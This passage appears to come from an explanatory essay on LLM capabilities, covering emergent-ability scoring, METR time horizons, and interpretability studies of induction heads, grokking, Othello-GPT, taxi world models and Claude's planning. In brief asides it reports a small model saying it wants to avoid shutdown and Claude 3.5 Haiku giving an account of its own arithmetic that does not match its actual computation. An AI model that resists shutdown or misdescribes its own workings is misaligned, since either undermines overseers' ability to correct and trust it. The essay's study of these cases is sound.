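A test with 100 questions would probably give the first model a score of zero, although it gets half its tokens right. If the loss in scaling laws is measured in natural logarithms, p is e^(−loss), so the chance of a perfect ten-token answer is e^(−10 × loss). As the loss falls smoothly towards zero, the score stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

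The same reasoning removes most of the drama from GPT-3's additions. If each sum has three digits, the chance of getting a single digit right is the cube root of the score:

| Parameters | Sums right | Implied chance per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | about 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The score on whole sums rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models, and by about 19 between the last two. The implied accuracy per digit rose by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so by this measure improvement slowed down. The per-digit estimate is rough, because GPT-3 does not read numbers one digit at a time and its errors are not independent. OpenAI trained no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, which makes any change in that range look abrupt.

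Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved gradually with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei identified there appeared under just two scoring methods. One requires an exact match, as in the calculation above. The other gives a model full marks on a multiple-choice question if it rates the right option most probable. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.45 to 0.55 takes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls only from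 0.30 to 0.20. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

A later paper, *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), reports this effect across 19 models on a benchmark of Korean reasoning problems. Accuracy seemed to rise suddenly at a certain amount of training computation. In one set of problems the last step was a simple division, which nobody regards as an emergent ability. The researchers suspect that mistakes in earlier steps had accumulated, and that scores would rise steadily if they split the problems into smaller pieces.

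Partial credit can mislead too, because a score that counts correct digits can rate a badly wrong answer highly. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2026), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*, give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but has missed by 7,000. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) makes the same objection, that a score for arithmetic should penalise an error in the first digit more than one in the last. Partial credit also rewards nearly correct sums, which are of little use to someone who needs the right answer.

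The calculation with ten tokens therefore explains why a jump occurs, but the jump is still real, because a program that gets 80% of sums right is useful in a way that one that gets 1% right is not. The critique does weaken the claim that such changes come without warning, since a finer score would have shown earlier improvement. Wei's group had itself seen signs of this on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss was already improving at model sizes where accuracy had not changed, although they could not predict from this the size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

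### Jumps that survive finer scores

Some abrupt changes remain when researchers avoid all-or-nothing scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on twelve tasks repeatedly during training. They plotted each score against the model's pretraining loss instead of its size. On four of the tasks, including school mathematics problems and a broad exam called MMLU, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The pattern was the same for all three sizes. On the two exam benchmarks, it persisted under the Brier score, which varies continuously with the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers.

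They propose a new definition on this basis. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. If L is the loss and η the threshold, performance above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as L falls. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. Setting L equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

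N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

A smoothly declining loss can thus produce an ability that starts at a definite model size. This also explains why that size varies between model families, since a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. However, the formula requires only a bend in performance at η, and the improvement after that can be gradual.

Loss isn't a complete guide to a model's abilities either. Berti and co-authors cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text.

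The clearest thresholds come from experiments where researchers control the training text. In 2025 Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. A model learned almost none of the biographies until they exceeded a critical share of the mixture, even after training on each fact thousands of times. The researchers found a similar threshold when they increased the model's size. Both thresholds appeared in the loss on held-out text, a measure that gives partial credit.

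The jump may also be real but occur at a different model size depending on the random parameters from which training starts. Developers of large models usually train only one model of each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained between 200 and 250 small transformers of each size on counting and addition, changing only the random start. Near the critical size, the models split into those that had learned the task and those that had not, with few in between. The share that learned it rose gradually with size.

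A hypothetical example shows how this produces a jump. Suppose successful runs score 95% and failed runs score 5%. The chance of success is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 90% for a large one. The average score rises evenly, from 14% to 50% to 86%, but a developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see 5%, then either 5% or 95%, then 95%.

The two groups stayed separate when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the loss on each answer's worst token. They found a similar split in a less artificial setting, when they reset the last layers of two Qwen models and retrained each model 80 times. Such dependence on the starting point is plausible. Havlík cites a finding that changing one initial parameter by about one part in ten billion can alter the result as much as choosing new random values for all of them.

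This may also explain why large surveys of real models don't show abrupt changes. Sun and Wang, whose 2025 analysis Berti and co-authors summarise, looked at 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The curves were continuous, sometimes wavy, and on a few benchmarks they turned down for the largest models. But the models came from many developers with different training text, so any abrupt changes in individual models would occur at different sizes, and the average would blur them.

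### Small models and short training runs

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report abrupt changes in a small network during training, which suggests that abrupt change is not what separates LLMs from older and smaller programs. The researchers trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. During training they tracked the length of the words it produced, how many were real words, and how varied its vocabulary was.

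Early in training, the output changed from fragments to recognisable words. Several of these measures shifted at the same point, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong conclude that such reorganisations happen generally when language models are trained and do not require a large model.

Their measures are open to Schaeffer's objection, though, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is. A model with an 80% chance of getting each letter right spells a five-letter word correctly 33% of the time, and one with a 95% chance does so 77% of the time. The fact that several measures changed together is stronger evidence than any single curve, but it comes from a tiny model and a small text. It supports the claim that sudden-looking changes are common more than the claim that the network reorganised itself.

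### In-context learning as the common cause

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) question whether there are many new abilities to explain. Most of the tests that Wei's group collected put worked examples in the prompt. A model that gets better at following examples will improve at all of these tasks, whatever their subject.

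To separate the two, Lu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, testing models from four families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of these tests knowledge of Hinduism, which a model can recall from memory, and the other tests the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues conclude that the supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language.

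If they are right, the long list of surprising abilities reduces to one. Earlier software lacked that ability, at least over such a range of tasks, but in OpenAI's tests it had grown fairly steadily with the size of GPT-3. So their result favours the view that language models gained a new ability gradually.

The models in the study are now old, and Berti and co-authors doubt that its conclusion applies to systems such as OpenAI's o3, which answers difficult science questions far better. However, developers have since trained models directly on problems with checkable answers. High scores from these systems show that LLMs can now do more than follow examples, but not which abilities earlier models gained from next-token training.

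### From two seconds to twelve hours

Most benchmarks cannot follow progress for long, because early models score nothing and later ones get everything right. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, devised a measure with a much wider range for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took between one second and 16 hours, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form:

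P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b controls how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model takes.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3, from 2025, one of about 110 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values for more recent models from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, including these:

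| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |

The time horizon grew about 21,600-fold from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, which is just over 14 doublings in seven years, or one about every six months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average doubling time of seven months up to early 2025, possibly falling to four months in 2024.

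Individual models can still come as a surprise. In January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by early March considered this much too low because of Opus 4.6 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The size of the improvement, however, depends on the success rate used. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold but the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold, and the uncertainty intervals for the 50% figures overlap. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the tests include few very long tasks and METR often had to guess how long people would need for them.

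The unit of measurement can also create or hide a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a series of models improved at a constant rate, their time horizons would seem to jump between 2 and 30 minutes.

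The overall trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

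All the original tasks involve software or research, and most have answers that a program can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Steady progress on programming tasks doesn't show how fast models will improve at work that depends on judgement.

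### What the shape of a curve can show

METR's trend is about as smooth as such measurements get. It begins with a model that could barely do two seconds of a programmer's work, while Opus 4.6 can do about half of the tasks that take a programmer 12 hours. The last model could gain abilities that the first one lacked without any single dramatic step, so smooth improvement among LLMs is not evidence that they merely continue what earlier software could do.

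A sudden jump in ability is equally weak evidence of a break from earlier software. The most famous jump is in three-digit addition, which was new compared with smaller versions of GPT-3, but pocket calculators could already do it in the 1970s.

Both kinds of curve plot ability against the size, loss or release date of neural language models, so they leave out ELIZA and search engines. Only direct comparisons with earlier kinds of program, such as the one between GPT-3 and n-gram models on newly invented words, help show whether large language models are a qualitative change. The difference they find is the same whether the ability appeared between two model sizes or built up across ten.

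## What language models compute internally

An LLM might do something no earlier program could do but still use an old method, such as looking up answers in a very large table or index. To find out, researchers examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes a prompt. They check whether they can read something from the activations, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. Then they change those numbers and see whether the output changes to match. The second step is necessary because activations can contain information that the network doesn't use.

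### N-gram stages in training

Early in training, a neural language model's predictions look a lot like those of an n-gram model. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training with three simple measures: how common a word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close its meaning is to the words before it. The last measure would favour "pilot" in a sentence about an aeroplane. None of the test sentences appeared in the models' training text.

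Early in training, the models' probabilities mostly followed word frequency. They then came to resemble counts of word pairs, and later of sequences up to five words long, the longest the researchers measured. When word frequency had the most influence, the three measures together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. They then explained less, especially for the largest models, but always at least half after the earliest training steps.

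The order was the same in transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in small versions of Mamba and RWKV, two newer designs that do not use a transformer's attention. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any system learning to predict the next word may have to go through these stages. Nguyen had used n-gram rules to find evidence of a similar early stage in transformers.

This is good evidence of continuity. But as with the longest-match index, agreement on common words and phrases doesn't mean that half of what a trained model does is counting. The largest models also began to outperform smaller ones on benchmarks during the last stage, when the simple measures fitted them worst.

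### Counting within the prompt

A trained transformer can also behave like an n-gram model of a text it has never seen. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with artificial languages, each generated by a simple machine with 4 to 12 states. In each state, the machine printed one of up to four symbols, and that symbol determined its next state. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the network had to predict every next symbol. The test languages were new to the network, so it could learn which symbols follow which only from the prompt.

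The researchers then compared the transformer's probabilities with those of other methods. Their measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. If one method gives "a" 70% and "b" 30%, and another gives each 50%, the distance is 0.2. These are the average distances from a 12-layer transformer:

| Compared with the transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
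| N-gram frequencies from the prompt, combined by a small trained network | 0.16 |
| N-gram model of the prompt, using the last two symbols | 0.21 |
| Baum-Welch, a standard algorithm that tries to reconstruct the machine | 0.31 |
| The machine's true probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were closer to those of an n-gram model than to the true probabilities. This one had trained on only 2,500 examples; with enough training, transformers predicted the languages better than n-gram models did. Still, nobody had programmed this network to count, and training led it to something close to Markov's method. A conventional n-gram model does its counting before anyone uses it, but the transformer's predictions reflect counts from its current prompt.

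### Induction heads

The simplest known mechanism of this kind is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt. If A was followed by B before, an induction head makes B more probable when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers work together to do this. Take the made-up string "vek lum dop vek", and suppose each word is one token. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each position:

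| Position | Token | Information added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | vek | None |
| 2 | lum | The previous token is "vek" |
| 3 | dop | The previous token is "lum" |
| 4 | vek | The previous token is "dop" |

In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, "vek", with the information added at each earlier position. Position 2 matches, so the head attends most to that position. It copies the token there, "lum", which raises the probability that "lum" comes next.

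*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "lum" and the second "vek" have nothing in common until the first layer connects them. Kendiukhov (2025) points out in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that a transformer with no attention layers can do no more than a table of word pairs. One attention layer adds patterns that skip over words, and two make induction heads possible.

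A table fixed at training time cannot copy a pattern that first appears in the prompt. A bigram table has one row for "vek", so it makes the same prediction after "vek lum dop vek" and "vek dop lum vek". But the pattern continues with "lum" in the first prompt and "dop" in the second. A table with longer contexts could tell them apart only if it had a row for each sequence. Researchers often look for induction heads by repeating a random sequence of 50 tokens, which almost certainly does not appear in the training text.

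Older software can copy from its input if a programmer writes a rule for it. Gzip, for example, replaces a repeated string with a reference to an earlier copy. A transformer learns the rule in training and can learn more elaborate versions. In Akyürek and colleagues' transformer, two attention heads recorded the two previous tokens, and a later head found places in the prompt where the same pair had occurred. When the researchers built similar heads into language models with 340 million parameters, perplexity on ordinary text fell by up to 6.7%.

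### From copying to recognising a task

Exact copying would not explain how an LLM learns a new task from examples, because the next case usually differs from all of them. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested whether induction heads help with looser patterns. One task used the label "Foo" for a fruit paired with an animal, such as "grape shark", and "Bar" for a piece of furniture paired with a profession, such as "couch soldier". After ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B labelled 99.4% of new pairs correctly.

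The researchers then disabled the 3% of heads that showed the induction pattern most strongly, by replacing their outputs with an average. Accuracy fell to 69.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers lowered accuracy only to 98.3%. Blocking only the attention from each token to tokens that had followed similar ones lowered accuracy to 82.2%, so the pattern itself accounted for part of the effect.

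Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that another type of head may be more important. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, such as giving a word's opposite, and inserted the average into prompts whose examples had the wrong answers. If this made the right answer more probable, the head's output contained information about the task. Such an output is called a function vector.

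Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced the models' ability to learn from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did little more harm than disabling random ones, as long as the function-vector heads still worked. Some heads are of both types, which may explain why earlier experiments attributed more of this ability to induction heads.

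Many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed later in training, but the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the network learn the more complex one. If so, a method close to counting helps produce one that has no counterpart in an n-gram model, which cannot represent "give the opposite" separately from particular words.

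### A calculation that replaces a table

Sometimes a network first memorises answers and then learns to calculate them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, subtracting 113 whenever the total was 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

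The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the other pairs, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. By then it was adding numbers as angles, which is similar to adding hours on a clock face. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours is 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

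The network stores sines and cosines for each number and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For inputs a and b, it then scores every possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) because with only one, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With k at 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. With k at 35, the same answer scores −0.99, so its total is well below the right answer's.

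To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's predictions much worse. Keeping only the components involving those five reduced its loss by 70%, so the other components had been slightly harmful.

The network built most of the calculation between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Accuracy jumped later, when a penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers. Without this penalty or a similar constraint, the network only memorised answers.

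*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that networks trained with different settings can solve the same problem by different mechanisms. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in a network that generates images. The ability to learn such a procedure distinguishes LLMs from count tables, but not from other neural networks.

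### The board inside Othello-GPT

Some networks also track a situation that their input never describes directly. In the board game Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, without the rules, the colours or the layout of the board.

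Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on the full test set was only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the board from Othello-GPT's activations. Using activations from the best layer, it got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time. With an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, it was wrong about 26% of the time, so the probe was not working out the board by itself.

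Finally, they altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, for instance from a white disc to a black one. If Othello-GPT used this representation, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 tests, the new predictions differed from the correct set by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. Another 1,000 tests used altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the average error fell from 2.59 moves to 0.06.

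These impossible boards are the best evidence against lookup, because no record of past games could contain them. Krakauer and colleagues were unsure whether the network used its internal representation of the board, and this experiment strongly suggests that it did. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler form of that representation, in which each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty" and researchers can change a square's represented state by adding a single vector.

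### Taxi rides through Manhattan

A model can also predict well while seeming to represent its world very inaccurately. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models gave a legal next turn almost 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections.

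However, accuracy on the next step can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full.

They therefore tested longer sequences with the method Shalizi recommends, which includes checking whether a model allows the same onward journeys after two routes to the same corner. The models often failed. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. The models also did much worse when they had to take detours.

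In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas gave a different explanation for these failures. They found an accurate map in the activations of one of the models, which had learned from random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. When they changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination, the model's next turn reached the destination in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test this way. To test whether the map included streets, they inserted an intersection into the activations and gave the model a turn. The signal for the correct next intersection was the strongest for 76.6% of streets and among the top five for 93.3%.

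The model also represents the direction of the destination, in what the researchers call a goal compass. When they set the compass to north, the taxi went north. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

The model made these errors because it misidentified the taxi's position on this map. It has to represent more than 4,500 intersections in a vector of 1,600 numbers, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. When the taxi was far from its destination late in a long ride, the signal for its true position weakened, and the pattern for another intersection could trigger an illegal turn. Such situations are very rare in the training routes but much more common in the tests. Removing the interfering signals reduced the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

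Beckmann and colleagues also rechecked 94 pairs of routes on which the model had failed the test of equivalent journeys. In every case its activations encoded the correct corner for both routes, so its behaviour alone had been a poor guide to whether it had a map.

The model still made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides in a severe detour test, which a conventional navigation program with a correct map would never do. Beckmann and colleagues' detailed analysis covers only the model trained on random routes, so the models trained on shortest paths may have worse maps.

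A model can also make accurate predictions without using the right underlying law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted the paths of planets very well. When researchers tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of information about forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. The taxi study is a reason for some caution about this test, which relies on the model's outputs.

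### Planning a rhyme

Othello-GPT and the taxi models were not trained on ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial LLM that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximation of the model that was easier to interpret, using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced how the features affected one another on a given prompt, then checked the result by altering the features in the original model.

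This gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The results therefore show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

In one case, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which leads into the comparison.

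When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In this couplet, changing the features had an effect only at the line break. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a line about rain, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

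The model still wrote one token at a time, but a word it had not yet reached influenced the words before it. This counts against Shalizi's claim that LLMs are not planning systems, at least if choosing a later word first counts as planning. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed the features.

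### The same idea in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three cases, with separate features for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

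The three prompts have no words in common, so a word-count table would need separate entries for each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. One representation of "opposite" works for different words and languages, which is a limited example of what Krakauer and colleagues call doing "more with less".

### Patchworks of rules

Many of the mechanisms that researchers have found fall between plain lookup and a single general method. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It activated features for Texas and then for Austin, and when they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The model was reasoning in two steps, but it was also using a direct association between Dallas and Austin at the same time.

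The model also combines separate methods to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the total at around 92. Another works out the last digit from a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5, so a fairly rough estimate is enough to pick out 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as people learn at school, but this did not match the computation they had traced.

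This method includes a table of the 100 combinations of last digits, while a table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000 entries. A patchwork like this could work well on short sums but not on longer ones, which would fit the sharp drop in GPT-3's accuracy on larger numbers.

The model also uses the rule about 6 and 9 in text that contains no addition problem. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The features for 6 and 9 were active, and when the researchers replaced them with those for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The citation does not include 1959 or an instruction to add, so the model had to supply the number and the operation before it could use a memorised rule.

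## Whether their answers are retrieved or new

A search engine answers a question by finding an answer that somebody has already written. If an LLM is a more convenient search engine, researchers should be able to trace its answers to its training text. They have looked for such traces in the wording of the answers and in the training documents that most influenced those answers. More recently, they have had harder cases to examine, in which a model solves a mathematical problem that nobody had solved before.

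### How much of the wording is copied

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, counted how many word sequences in generated text did not appear in the training text. They tested an LSTM and two kinds of transformer trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued 1,000 passages, writing about 1,000 words for each. The researchers compared these with human-written continuations that the models had not seen.

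Short word sequences were new less often in the models' text than in human text. In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of word pairs were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, it was 17% to 22%, compared with 31%. But most sequences of five words or more were new in every model's text, and beyond six words the models copied less than people did.

New word sequences alone don't show that a model does more than count which words follow which. Even a bigram model constantly joins familiar word pairs into new five-word sequences, and almost all sequences of randomly chosen words would be new. McCoy and colleagues therefore also looked at grammar and found that 74% of the sentences from one transformer had an overall structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 also coined words such as "Swissified" and "IKEA-ness" by adding regular endings to names. Its new text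 was usually grammatical but fairly often contradicted itself.

All the models occasionally copied 100 words or more, and GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of over 1,000 words. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the models copy these long passages because the training text repeats them. Their Wikipedia collection has 159 articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and many share whole sentences. All three models trained on Wikipedia reproduced one 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in the collection.

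The balance between copying and novelty varies between models. In 2024 William Merrill, Noah Smith and Yanai Elazar made a similar count for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the Pile, and got nearly the opposite result. Pythia's text had more new short sequences than human text but fewer new sequences longer than four words, and the larger Pythia models copied more.

Some models have memorised large parts of famous books. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, this probability was above one half, which requires the model to give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the share was only 0.13%. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported getting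 Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel after bypassing its safeguards. An LLM can therefore work as a store of documents, at least for text that appears often on the web.

Newer tools let people check a single answer against a model's training text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, highlights phrases in an answer from one of the institute's own models that occur word for word in that model's training text. It uses the infini-gram index to search trillions of tokens in a few seconds. A match does not prove that the model took the phrase from that document, since two people can write the same phrase independently.

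The lack of a match does not show that an idea is new, either. "France is governed from Paris" shares no two-word sequence with "Paris is the capital of France", but anyone who has read one could write the other. Conversely, a new proof may be full of stock phrases such as "suppose for contradiction that". To find out where an answer came from, researchers need a method that does not rely on matching words.

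### Which documents affect an answer

One such method estimates how much a particular training document raised or lowered the probability of an answer. Retraining the model without each document would cost far too much, so researchers use an approximation called an influence function. In simplified form:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g is the gradient, the direction in which moving the parameters makes a text more probable. H⁻¹ corrects for the loss being more sensitive to some movements than others. The influence is positive if moving the parameters to fit the document also makes the answer more probable.

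In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they asked models whether they would agree to be shut down. A model with 810 million parameters replied that it wanted to continue existing. The training passages that most influenced this reply mostly shared words with it and had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, the most influential passages were about related themes, such as survival and AI with humanlike emotions. Larger models were also more strongly influenced by passages with the same meaning in other languages.

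But even the large model depended on word order. Passages in which "the first President of the United States" came before "George Washington" helped it complete a sentence in that order, while passages with the two phrases reversed had almost no influence. A search engine's inverted index finds the document either way, so in this respect the LLM was worse at using the text it was trained on.

Laura Ruis and colleagues used the method in 2024 to compare factual questions with mathematical ones. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and about 7% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

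The documents that influenced answers to the mathematical questions usually showed a method. For example, a question might ask for the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 10), which is (10 − 2) / (3 − 1), or 4. An influential document might give the formula, or code that calculates slopes, with different numbers. The same documents tended to influence answers to other slope questions too, whereas the documents that influenced one factual answer had little influence on others.

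This resembles how a student uses a textbook more than how a search engine uses an index, though the models still learned their methods from people. The study covered only simple mathematics and a small sample of the training text, but it suggests that "retrieval" describes an LLM's answers to factual questions better than its calculations.

### Unlikely answers and altered problems

A model that has learned a method should apply it to unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression*, the 2023 paper that Shalizi cites against the idea that LLMs reason. One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". The procedure is the same for every message, so a ten-line program could decode them all. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when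 the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13% when it was an improbable one.

The group repeated the tests in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. Training on checkable answers had reduced the effect of probability, but o1's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable, and it used more tokens on the improbable ones.

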